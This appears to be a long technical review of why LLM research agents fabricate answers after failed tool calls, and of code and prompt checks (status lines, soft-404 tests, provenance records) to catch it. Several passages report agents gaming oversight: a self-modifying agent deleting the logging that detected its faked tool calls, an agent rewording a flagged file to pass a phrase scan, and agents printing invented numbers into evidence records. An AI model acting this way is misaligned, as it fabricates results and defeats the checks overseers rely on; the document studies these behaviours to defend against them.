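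### Giving the model a way to fail

Most developers can't retrain a model, but they can change its prompt. Sethi and colleagues audited nine framework prompts and found none that covers a failed tool call, so the model is instructed to answer and has no alternative when it can't.

Their remedy is to make the model begin every reply with one of two lines:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
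```

The prompt tells the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool didn't return a usable value for the question. It lists errors, empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape as examples. The model writes its answer on the next line.

Sethi and colleagues compared this with two prompts that told the model to verify the tool's output but gave it no alternative to answering. One added the verification instruction to the original prompt, and the other substituted it for the sentence telling the model to base its answer on the tool's value. They tested all four versions on the same 688 failed lookups.

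| Prompt | Dishonest responses | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.10% | – | – |
| Verification added | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| Verification replaces reliance on the tool | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| Status line added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

The status line cut dishonest responses from 97 to 6. The original instruction to rely on the tool stayed in place, so that instruction can't be the main cause of the fabrication. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a named state it can enter instead of answering. A model told only to check the data may find it useless and still have no option except to answer.

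This explanation is plausible, but the status line also makes the model commit to a verdict before it writes the answer, which may help by itself, and the prompt describes most of the failures in the test. Sethi and colleagues chose the wording on half of their fictional systems and confirmed it on the other half, but both halves contained the same eight kinds of failure. Nobody has shown that the line works as well for a failure the prompt doesn't mention, such as a login page.

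Adding the same text to the frameworks' own prompts produced a smaller gain. Dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt (on the second half of the systems), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. These are still good reductions for a few lines of text, but almost half of the dishonest responses remained with smolagents.

All these results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other models may respond quite differently, as they did when Dip and colleagues allowed them to abstain in the counting experiment.

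### Failures the model doesn't notice

A prompt can make a model more likely to report the failures it detects without helping it detect more of them. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause to their prompt telling the agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but the benefit varied with the type of fault.

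| Fault | Fabricated, original prompt | Fabricated, honesty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

The clause helped when the agent received an explicit error. It made no difference with partial data, because an agent that treats the rows it has as the full set won't identify its conclusion as invented. The agent that added up half a company's revenue would still have reported $32,000 while following the clause.

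The status line removed fabrications only after failures that came without an error, but this doesn't show that it can do what the honesty prompt couldn't, because most of those failures were visible in the content. A model that reads "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!" where a balance should be can see that something is wrong if the prompt makes it check, whereas half a sales table looks like a complete, smaller one. Neither group tried the other's prompt, so a status line might also do better on partial data. It would probably help only when the agent has a clue that something is missing, such as a page count or a contents list.

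The argument that the model is best placed to notice a failure applies only when the content shows that something is missing. The model can recognise a login page, or detect that forty pages of Corvane's report contain no emissions figure for 2025. When the content gives no such sign, the model has no advantage over code. Code may even do better, for instance by comparing the number of rows received with the total the server reported.

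When a clue does exist, the model needs a chance to reason about it. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more when they couldn't write out their reasoning, in every model and for every type of fault. After malformed output, for example, fabrication rose from 16% to 28%. A developer who suppresses the reasoning to save time or money therefore removes one of the few chances an agent has to catch bad data. A status line may work partly by restoring a little of that reasoning, because it makes the model judge the data before using it.

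But more reasoning doesn't guarantee more honesty. Astra's failure rate in the search test was 1.6% with the maximum reasoning budget. When OpenAI gave it simulated time limits ranging from four minutes to a year, the rate was between 2.5% and 3.3% and hardly changed with the length of the limit.

### Letting code read the status line

The status line also lets a program detect the failure, which matters at least as much as its first use. A program can easily read a fixed first line, but it would struggle to find an honest sentence in the middle of a paragraph. Once it has read the model's judgment of the content, the program can enforce it by stopping the task and controlling what reaches the user.

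```
line = first line of the model's reply

if the record holds no usable content:         report failure
else if line is "retrieval_status: OK":        pass the answer to the next check
else if line is "retrieval_status: FAILED":    report failure
else:                                          report failure
```

The last branch covers replies in which the line is missing or garbled. These are suspect because Sethi and colleagues found that 45.8 to 49.1% of responses without the line were fabrications. A program that searched only for the word FAILED would accept all the replies this branch covers. Some of the six dishonest responses that remained under the status-line prompt may have been of this kind, and the last branch would have stopped those too.

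The code should discard the model's explanation along with its answer. Sethi and colleagues saw replies in which a correct FAILED line was followed by a false reason for the failure, and earlier research suggests that added safety wording can make agents blame rules that don't exist. A failure report generated from the retrieval record avoids this problem.

The line itself can be wrong in two ways.

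| Status line | Usable content arrived | No usable content arrived |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The answer goes to the next check | A fabrication may reach the user |
| FAILED | False stop | The code reports the failure |
| Missing or garbled | False stop | The code reports the failure |

A mistaken OK is the more dangerous error. Code can overrule it when the retrieval record shows that every fetch timed out or returned an error, so the program above checks the record first. But code can't overrule an OK based on half a table, because the record shows a successful fetch. In principle, a developer could search the model's written reasoning for doubts missing from the status line. That may become harder, since OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

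Sethi and colleagues report that 99.7 to 99.9% of FAILED lines in their test came with an honest account of the failure. This is good evidence that models which write FAILED don't then go on to invent a value. But how often models write FAILED when the data are fine is unknown. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score.

Other experiments suggest that asking a model to monitor itself can reduce its accuracy slightly or severely. The honesty prompt lowered accuracy on the longer tasks by only 0.7 percentage points, from 45.6% to 44.9%. But accuracy on fault-free tasks fell sharply when Dip and colleagues left the GPT-5.6 models to run their own checks.

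The status-line prompt also counts an empty result as a failure, but an empty result is sometimes the answer. If a user asks whether Corvane has any recorded pollution fines and a working register returns no entries, the correct reply is that the register lists none, but a model that follows the prompt literally will write FAILED. A developer could add a third status for a search that worked and found nothing, though the model would then have to tell a working database from a broken one.

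One line per reply is also too coarse for a research report. An agent writing a 12-item profile of Corvane might have good sources for 11 items and nothing on emissions, and neither OK nor FAILED describes that. The model could give a status for each item in a separate step before writing. The code could then pass only the items marked OK to the writing model and apply the minimum-evidence rule to the rest. Sethi and colleagues tested only single lookups, so the accuracy of such a list is unknown.

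They also suggest using the status line as a target in training. This would suit the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, because a grader can check a fixed line more easily than it can judge whether a paragraph is candid. The training would have to include plenty of working tools as well as broken ones, and reward FAILED only when the tools are broken. Otherwise a model could earn the reward most easily by writing FAILED every time.

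## Whether a pipeline can recognise a failed fetch

All three views depend on the pipeline recognising a failed fetch. This is difficult when a reply is marked as a success but contains a login form, an error notice or an incomplete file.

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often pages returned with a success code lack their main content. A client that downloads pages without running their scripts requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 and received a success code for 60.2% of them. A language model labelled 20.9% of those pages as lacking their main content. When a second model reviewed a sample, the estimate for one part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%, so one page in five is a fair summary.

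The fault-injection experiments did not use a realistic mix of failures, but Zhang's figures give a rough one. About 24% of the failed fetches in this sample were unsignalled. If the model in the lookup test treated web pages as it treated the test's short replies, it would be dishonest after about 4.5% of failures at that share. The 24% figure may be low, because two-thirds of the addresses were sources cited in an older collection of AI-written answers, and many of those links now fail with an explicit error. Among pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, the unsignalled share was about 37%.

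### Disguised failures and their checks

Most disguised failures leave a trace that code can look for, but every check has a blind spot.

| What arrives | Check in code | A case the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error page with a success code (soft 404) | Request a random address on the same site and compare the replies | A site that returns proper errors for random addresses but redirects deleted articles to its homepage |
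| Login page | Look for a password field or a redirect to a login address | A subscription site that shows the article's opening paragraphs |
| Consent page | Look for consent wording with little other text | A consent page that includes a long privacy policy |
| Bot challenge | Search the text for known challenge phrases | A challenge with new wording or in another language |
| Page that needs JavaScript | Require a minimum length of text | An empty page with long menus and footers |
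| Truncated file | Compare the bytes and pages received with the declared totals | A complete download from which the parser later drops pages |
| Stale copy | Compare the copy's date with a limit set for the question | A page that shows today's date above last year's figures |
| Wrong document | Match the company, year and document type to the question | A subsidiary's report under the parent company's name |

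Web archivists have long detected soft 404s by requesting an address that shouldn't exist. If the site returns a proper error code, it handles missing pages correctly. If it returns a page almost identical to the one under test, both are probably error pages. *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages* (2011) used two altered addresses and discarded a page when both similarity scores were above 0.9. *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is* (2015) also compared pages to find disguised refusals and login pages, using a 93% threshold. This can work for login pages because many sites send the same form for any address.

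When Zhang requested random addresses, 13.1% of the sites that replied returned a success code. The labelling model labelled 28 of 172 such replies as ordinary content, because the site had sent its homepage or a list of articles with no hint of an error. Comparing a reply with the site's reply to another random address exposes many such pages, because 133 of 170 were at least 80% similar.

A server's correct 404 code can also reach the model only as text. In a transcript from *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), an agent received text for a missing ScienceDirect page, with "Page not found" in the title and the 404 in a warning line. Code that records the status before converting the page to text doesn't have to search the text for it.

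A pipeline should check for bot challenges by searching a page's visible text, not its scripts. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) points out that a site can load a bot-detection script without blocking anyone, so rejecting every page with such a script would discard good pages.

### How well the checks work

Zhang tested several checks on a reviewed sample. The table covers pages that an agent might plausibly request and leaves out the random addresses.

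| Check | Unusable pages found | Good pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text | 81% | 7% |
| Known challenge and block phrases | 9% | 2% |
| Similarity to the reply for a random address | 7% | 3% |
| Redirect to the homepage | 6% | 0% |
| Length, similarity and redirect combined | 79% | 6% |
| General language model (Qwen3-32B) | 50% | 6% |
| Trained text classifier | 87% | 13% |

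Requiring a minimum length catches most failed fetches. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, a survey of links from 2004 and 2005, already counted a success code with no content as a failure. The combined check's advantage is that it catches more random addresses, such as those a model invents. The language model did surprisingly badly because it mistook most pages that needed JavaScript for real content.

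Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 pages with a success code and 200 of them are unusable. The combined check would catch about 158 of the unusable pages and wrongly flag about 45 of the 800 good ones. About 5% of the pages that pass would still be unusable, compared with 20% before the check.

The pipeline can reload a flagged page in a full browser that runs its scripts. In Zhang's simulation, doing this only for flagged pages produced usable content for 81.4% of all pages, at an average of 5.8 seconds per page. Using the browser for every page produced usable content for 80.3% and took 20.6 seconds per page. The browser's output needs checking too. The browser received a success code for 43.5% of the pages that had explicitly refused the simple client, but some of those replies were challenges or block pages.

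These checks are much worse at catching truncated, stale or wrong documents, which can be long and well formed. Pages also lose part of their text without looking damaged. When both the simple client and the browser received the main content, 17.3% of the simple client's copies lacked more than a tenth of the sentences and figures, and most of those copies would pass a minimum-length check.

Structured data is easier to check than prose, because a wrong sentence in an otherwise normal paragraph breaks no format rule. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their learned rules on faults copied from real production incidents. The rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

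Code can check whether a document is stale by looking it up in a register of current versions, if one exists. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses such a lookup as its standard for judging whether models notice that a clause is no longer in force. The lookup flags exactly the clauses that the register marks as replaced, so it misses any replacement nobody has entered.

Wrong documents are the hardest to catch because everything in them may be genuine. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes near-duplicate items among its silent errors. A search tool that returns only the best match can make these errors even harder to catch. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) explains that such a reply looks the same whether one record fits or two, and that only a count or a full list shows the difference. If a register holds both Corvane Cement and Corvane Cement Holdings,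 the agent needs to see both names before it picks one.

Checking that the agent used its research tools doesn't help either. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two such rules on agents that extract values from product datasheets. One flags a run if the agent never used its navigation tools, and the other flags it if the agent never used its cross-checking tools. An agent that uses both kinds of tools on the wrong datasheet passes both rules.

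### What an empty result means

*No Results Is Not Absence*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, lists four causes of an empty search result besides true absence. It offers no data, but the causes are easy to recognise in practice.

| Cause | Example for Corvane | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong index | The database covers power stations, not cement works | Read the tool's statement of what it covers |
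| Malformed query | The database expects a registration number, not a name | Print the query that actually ran, and try other forms |
| Delayed indexing | Corvane filed its figures yesterday | Search for another record added yesterday |
| Missing permission | The agent's account can't see unpublished filings | Have the tool report when it has hidden records |
| True absence | Corvane never filed | Rule out the other causes, then check coverage |

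The tool should therefore report in its reply which index it searched and up to what date, the exact query it ran, whether access rules removed anything, and whether it searched every record or stopped after the best few matches. A typed "empty" result can carry these as extra fields.

Ruling out a broken search is still not enough to report that something doesn't exist. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set out the missing condition. Let *S*(*q*) be the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) the scope that the evidence covers. If the item doesn't appear, "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*) and

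*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*)

which means that everything the question asks about lies within what the evidence covers. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". In their example, a user asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the conference's papers justifies a "no". The top 20 search results don't, because they are incomplete, and neither does a complete index of the main track, because the paper could be in another track.

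If a working national register of pollution fines goes back only to 2015 and lists none for Corvane, the pipeline can't report that Corvane has never paid one, because that claim also covers earlier years and perhaps other countries.

Min and colleagues tested models from three families on this distinction and found that they often answered "no" from incomplete evidence. Prompting mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when complete evidence justified a "no". Code can do part of this check by comparing years and countries if the tool reports them as fields, but it can't easily determine whether "industrial sites" includes a quarry.

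*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on invented concepts, treats a term as non-existent if it doesn't appear in a large web corpus. The paper acknowledges that even this corpus may lack real terms and that it ends in 2023, so a newer term could wrongly count as invented.

### Test queries with known answers

The random web address is one example of a more general test, in which the pipeline sends a request whose correct result is known in advance. For a search tool, a developer can use three kinds of test query.

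A query for a record known to exist should find it. If the emissions database returns nothing for both Corvane and a large company known to be in it, the database or the connection is broken. A query for a made-up company should return nothing. If it returns five results, the tool always supplies the nearest matches, so getting results is no evidence that a company is in the index. A filter expected to exclude most records should reduce the number of results. If the count stays the same, the server has probably ignored the filter.

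A test query checks only the conditions it shares with the real query. Finding a company that has been in the database for ten years doesn't show that last week's filings have been indexed, so the test record should be recent. It should also be the same type as the missing record, and the test should run under the same account as the real query. The pipeline can save the test results in the retrieval record and reuse them for about an hour to limit extra requests. When the tests fail, the code should change the outcome from "empty" to an error.

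### Replacing bad data with an explicit denial

Sethi and colleagues suggest turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones before the model sees them, but they left this for future work. Kaynar and colleagues ran the closest test of the idea. They held constant the faulted tool call, its position in the task and the persistence of the fault, and changed only what the call returned: misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable. Four agents attempted 27 tasks three times with each kind of reply, giving 324 runs per kind.

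| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated less than half as often when they received a denial instead of partial data. They honestly reported failure about as often in both cases, so almost all of the reduction in fabrication was matched by an increase in correct answers. This is probably because every task had another route to the data, and an agent that knew a source was unavailable had reason to look for it. Without another route, the best possible result would have been more honest failures.

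The effect depended on the agent, and a clear signal did little for a model that tends to invent answers anyway. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial, while the small Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

This is the strongest evidence that recognising a failure pays off, but it doesn't show that a pipeline can recognise one. Kaynar and colleagues had planted the fault themselves, so their software knew exactly which reply to replace. A live pipeline has to find it among dozens of good replies. If its checks detect a share *r* of the faults and leave the rest in place, the expected fabrication rate on these tasks is

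35.2% − *r* × 19.2 percentage points

If a pipeline detected half the faults, the fabrication rate would be 25.6%. The experiment included no cases where good data was replaced by mistake, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from false alarms.

### When a model should judge the content

It is worth having a model judge the replies that pass the code checks, because a reply can be intact, current and from the right source and still not answer the question.

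A model should judge whether its context is sufficient to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer exists given the information in it. The model doesn't need to know the correct answer to judge this. For example, a text saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born, because a reader would have to guess the connection.

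Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 115 human-labelled examples by whether their context was sufficient. Many contained closely related but insufficient text. The model was right on 93.0%, with precision and recall both at 93.5%. It made about eight errors, split evenly between accepting insufficient contexts and rejecting sufficient ones. The sample is small, and the model is now two years old.

Later work on more difficult examples found larger errors. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built matched pairs in which one side supports an answer and the other doesn't, but the two otherwise look alike. They measured how often a judge scored the sufficient side higher; chance would give 50%. A frontier model reached 78.4%. Their scorer, RINSE, reached 83.7%, and its lowest result on any of the six datasets was 68.4%. RINSE adds up three signals: whether the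 passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a possible answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when given them together. These percentages measure ranking and aren't comparable with the 93.0%. A developer who used such scores to stop a task would still have to choose a cut-off and measure the errors it causes.

The same work shows why keyword matching is a poor substitute. Counting how many of a question's words appeared in a passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones in 99.3% of pairs, but the score fell to 57.3% when people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself. The first 40 pages of Corvane's report contain "emissions", "2025" and "tonnes", so a keyword check would accept them.

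The judge should see all the evidence for a question together. *SURE-RAG* (2026) stresses that sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages, since one passage may name a subsidiary and another give its emissions. Joren and colleagues also used a cheaper judge that read the text in chunks and accepted the whole text if any chunk was sufficient. This can miss an answer whose parts lie in different chunks.

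The pipeline should also make this judgement in a separate call, before the writing. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models of at most 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered. Models seem less likely to abstain when they have text to work from. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no retrieved text, but on only 18.6% when it had some.

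Joren and colleagues advise that models shouldn't always abstain when the context is insufficient, because they still answered correctly in 35 to 62% of such cases. This advice makes more sense for a chatbot whose users mainly want the right answer than for a research agent. Many of those correct answers came from memory or a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question, and a report that cites sources shouldn't present either as a finding.

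A sufficient context can also be false, because the definition requires only a plausible answer. Another company's report or a superseded edition can pass, so the judge can't replace the checks on identity and date. Judges that look for missing content also need to be calibrated on the pipeline's own documents. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that the detection rate for omissions and the false-alarm rate both rose steeply when the test moved from constructed notes to real ones.

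### The five addresses

For Corvane's 2025 emissions, only the three replies with success codes need further checks.

The data provider's page contains a password field and little text, so two simple checks, one for password fields and one for length, flag it. A random address on the same site would probably return the same form. If the provider showed a paragraph about Corvane above the form, the page might pass the length check, but a model checking whether the text is sufficient should detect that the paragraph contains no figure.

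For the emissions database, the code first searches for a company known to have a 2025 record. If that search also returns nothing, the database is broken. If it finds the record, the code searches for Corvane's registration number and its parent company's name. If those searches also return nothing, the agent can report that the database has no 2025 record for Corvane. It can't say that Corvane filed nothing unless the database is complete for that year.

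The annual report is the most dangerous of the three because its first 40 pages are genuine. If the download was cut off, the file may be smaller than the server declared, or the PDF may lack its normal end marker. If the download was complete but the parser stopped at page 40, both of those checks pass, and the code has to compare the file's page count with the number of pages extracted. A model judging sufficiency can also use the contents list, which puts the emissions table on page 61. It should reject the extract in any case, because the only emissions figure in it is for 2024. Had those pages included a provisional estimate for 2025, the model could have accepted the extract, and only the page count would have shown that the final table was missing.

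## Whether provenance checks catch what gets through

Some failed fetches will get past any set of checks, and a model with sound sources can still write a figure that none of them contains. Provenance checks are meant to catch the resulting errors by tracing the finished answer back to the retrieval record.

Such checks differ greatly in what they prove, and a false answer can pass any of them.

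| Check | What a pass proves | A false answer about Corvane that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The address exists | A page is at the cited address | 3.6 million tonnes in 2025, citing the annual report, which the agent never opened |
| This run fetched it | The agent received content from that address | The same figure, after the agent opened the first 40 pages |
| The words or number occur | The stored content contains them | 3.8 million tonnes in 2025, which is the 2024 figure |
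| The passage supports the claim | A reader of the passage would accept the claim | 1.2 million tonnes in 2025, from a subsidiary's report filed under Corvane's name |
| The sources cover the conclusion | The evidence addresses everything the conclusion asserts | A total for all of Corvane's plants, from a table whose last rows the parser dropped |

Ordinary code can run the first three checks. The other two need a judgement about meaning, so they usually need a model.

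### Invented addresses

Models sometimes cite web pages that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens in 23,269 addresses cited by ten commercial systems. To tell a dead link from an invented one, they used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages:

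```
request the address
if the reply is a success or a 403:    do not count the address as dead
otherwise, look for any archived copy
    a copy exists:                     stale, a real page that has gone
    no copy exists:                    invented
```

A 403 usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. In a sample of such pages, 99.7% were live when opened in a full browser. The table shows five of the ten systems.

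| System | Addresses checked | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Gemini's agent cited an average of 113 addresses per question, so about 15 in each report had probably never existed. The two research agents together had an invention rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the two agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight search models, so the comparison is mostly evidence about Gemini's agent.

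Rao and colleagues describe their invention rates as lower bounds. That is doubtful, because the method counts real pages missing from the archive as invented. This error is probably largest for obscure documents. The method also accepts any page that loads, including an error page sent with a success code.

To test a remedy, the researchers gave three models a tool that checks web addresses and let them revise their citations over several rounds. On 435 questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure for GPT-5.1 may be too low, since the paper also classes 1.8% of that model's final addresses as invented.

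The tool could not classify 10 to 20% of the final addresses, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocking. In a browser audit of 600 such addresses, 89% were live or merely blocked. A pipeline that deleted every unconfirmed citation would therefore discard many good ones.

A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 invented addresses remained. Code could have removed them without relying on the model.

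The experiment also measured only whether cited URLs worked, not whether the pages supported the claims. A model can write an unsupported sentence and, after a check flags the citation as dead, replace it with a live page on the same topic. The new citation then passes even though the sentence is still unsupported.

### What the run fetched

A pipeline with a retrieval record can rule out invented web addresses more simply. Its fetch tool gives every stored passage an identifier, and the writing model cites that identifier instead of a web address. Code then looks up the identifier in the record and prints the matching address. An invented identifier can't reach the user because it has no match in the record.

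Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent invented fewer URLs because it could cite only pages it had visited, though they had no access to its internal design.

The identifiers can come from a hash, a short fingerprint that code computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.

```
store(reply, run):
    document_id = hash(reply.bytes)
    text        = parse(reply.bytes)
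    for each passage in text:
        passage_id = document_id + start position + end position
        record.save(run, passage_id, passage, hash(passage),
                    final address, time, outcome)

was_fetched(passage_id, run):
    entry = record.find(run, passage_id)
    return entry exists
       and entry.outcome is USABLE
       and hash(entry.passage) equals entry.hash
```

Checking the run number stops an agent from citing a page it opened only in an earlier run. Checking the final address catches redirects, since a site may send a request for a deleted article to its homepage. Code should also label search snippets so that they don't count as documents the agent has read.

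A matching hash proves only that the passage under test is the one the fetch tool stored. The passage could still be false or incomplete. For example, the truncated copy of Corvane's report has a valid hash. Knowing that the agent opened the report also doesn't show that the figure of 3.6 million tonnes came from it.

### Matching words and numbers

The next check looks for the claim's content inside the cited passage.

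```
occurs(claim, passage):
    if the claim quotes words:
        require the same words in the passage, ignoring spacing and line breaks
    for each number in the claim:
        convert it and the passage's numbers to the same units
        require a match within the claim's rounding
        or a recorded calculation whose inputs all pass this check
```

Without unit conversion, code would reject "3.5 million tonnes" when the source has "3,500 kt". Calculations are allowed so that an answer can include figures that no source states. If Corvane emitted 4.0 million tonnes in 2023 and 3.8 million in 2024, code can compute the 5% fall and save both inputs with the result. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor is more lenient, since it flags an answer only when none of its main values appears in any tool output.

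Some invented numbers will match by chance. If an agent picks one of *N* plausible values and *m* of them occur somewhere in the text, the chance of a match is *m*/*N*. Suppose the agent invents a figure between 3.0 and 3.9, to one decimal place. If four of those ten numbers appear in the forty pages as growth rates, dividends or note numbers, the invented figure has a 40% chance of passing. An invented figure given to the nearest tonne would have almost no chance of passing.

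Searching only the cited passage reduces *m*, and so does requiring the unit beside the number. Neither check would stop the agent from presenting 3.8 million tonnes as the figure for 2025, because that number is genuine and has the right unit. For tables, the parser can store each cell with its row and column headings, and the code can then require "2025" as well as "3.8". In running text, the year may be two sentences away, so matching can't confirm that the number belongs to that year.

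### Three systems that enforce provenance in code

Developers of agents that run scientific experiments have built similar rules into working systems. The systems below differ in how strict they are and how well they have been tested.

| System | What code requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EviBound | A finished run in the experiment log, with the promised files | 8 tasks, each run once |
| Astrophysics pipeline | Each number occurs in a reviewed tool's output or the request, or the report gives its location in a paper | 4 analyses, one of which was repeated in 6 runs |
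| OmniScientist | Each reported number occurs in real program output | 36 datasets, one main run each |

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a system with two gates. Before a task runs, an approval gate examines a contract that names the run, the files and the measurements the task must produce. The gate rejects placeholders and requires three agents to approve. After the task, a verification gate queries MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments, to confirm that the run exists and finished and that the promised files are present. It checks the measured values only if the contract requires it.

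With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, and none of the claims had verifiable evidence. Chen reports two false claims with only the verification gate and none with both the verification and approval gates, and concludes that both gates are necessary. But the verification gate blocked those two claims, so neither would have reached a report. The approval gate saved time by stopping badly specified tasks before they ran, but the experiment doesn't show that it stopped any false claims. It also blocked a task that had passed with verification alone, because the contract contained placeholders.

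A query to the log always gives the same answer, so Chen argues that one run per task is enough. But an agent may fabricate in one run and not in the next.

The astrophysics pipeline, which analyses X-ray observations, has stricter rules about what counts as evidence. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) lists what can never support a number: command-line output, web pages and files the agent reads, failed calls, and anything computed from synthetic data. Each cited output must also match its recorded hash. If the validator rejects a report, the agent gets it back with the reasons.

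A web research agent couldn't adopt this rule, because nearly all its evidence comes from web pages. The closest provision lets an agent cite numbers from published papers if it gives their location. The code doesn't look the numbers up, because text extracted from PDFs is unreliable. For the kind of evidence a research agent mostly uses, the validator therefore accepts what the agent reports without checking it.

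Zhou planted 65 defects in the pipeline's analysis tools, and the checks stopped 64 of them. This tests the checks on new tools but not the rule about numbers. The best evidence on that rule is one incident in the repeated analysis, in which an agent computed two values in a command-line session and the final report listed both as "not measured". The validator may not have needed to block them, because another agent had already set them aside for lacking a correction for background radiation.

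*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a system that takes a dataset and writes a scientific paper, applies the simplest rule. It collects everything the agent's programs print and rejects any result containing a number missing from that text. A more detailed list of the system's checks also includes a threshold of 60% of the reported numbers, which would be much weaker on its own.

In 36 runs, OmniScientist's checks on ideas and experiments rejected the agent's work 115 times, but only one rejection was for a number that no program had printed. The most common problem was an agent presenting a statistically insignificant analysis as a finding, which caused 51 rejections in 26 runs. Li and colleagues infer that outright fabrication is rare because agents normally copy their numbers from real output.

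The single rejection fits that explanation, but it would also fit a check that misses most fabrications. No one planted false numbers to test how many the rule would catch. Having the rule also didn't guarantee that every paper passed, since OmniScientist still wrote the manuscript for one run that used up its allowed steps without clearing the experiment checks.

All three systems check the results of experiments, and none has been tested on claims drawn from web sources. They show that developers can build such rules into a working agent with tolerable overhead. With EviBound, the eight tasks took 26 minutes instead of 24. We don't know how many fabrications the rules would catch in a research report.

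### Who writes the record

A provenance check is only as reliable as the record it checks against. In OmniScientist, the agent writes the programs whose output serves as evidence, so a program containing the line `print(0.94)` puts 0.94 into the record, and the number passes the check. OmniScientist requires at least one program to load the real dataset, but that program can still print a number unrelated to the data. An agent can defeat EviBound in the same way by logging an invented accuracy to MLflow.

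An agent that can edit the record may do so if that improves its score. Zhou recounts an experiment in which researchers tried to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, from faking tool calls. Its code logged a marker at each real call, and a script counted how often the model copied the marker into its own text. The agent removed the logging and got a perfect score while still faking calls.

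The astrophysics pipeline closes more of these gaps. It accepts numbers only from tools that have passed automatic tests and a review by another company's model. The operating system also blocks agents from accessing the code that performs the checks.

For web research, the fetch tool should write each record entry as the reply arrives, in storage the agent can't change. The record shouldn't include the agent's notes, its summaries or its subagents' reports as evidence. Otherwise an agent could save "2025 emissions: 3.6 million tonnes" in a notes file, open the file later and create a record entry with that figure. The code can prevent this by marking every file the agent has written and excluding those files as sources.

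An agent can get past a check based only on wording by rewording its file. The astrophysics pipeline scans new tools for 35 phrases that often accompany invented data, such as "synthetic". In one case it rejected a test file for containing that word. The agent reworded the file and resubmitted it, and the reviewing model approved it even though the file still created tables of hand-picked values.

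### Whether the passage supports the claim

Even when a number is genuine, the sentence around it may be wrong, and checking that requires reading the cited passage. A pipeline can give a separate model only the claim and the passage, and have it decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a position paper with no experiment of its own, propose two measures for a whole report. Coverage is the share of claims that trace back to a source. Soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim:

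soundness = (number of claim–source pairs with *v*(*c*, *s*) > *τ*) / (number of claim–source pairs)

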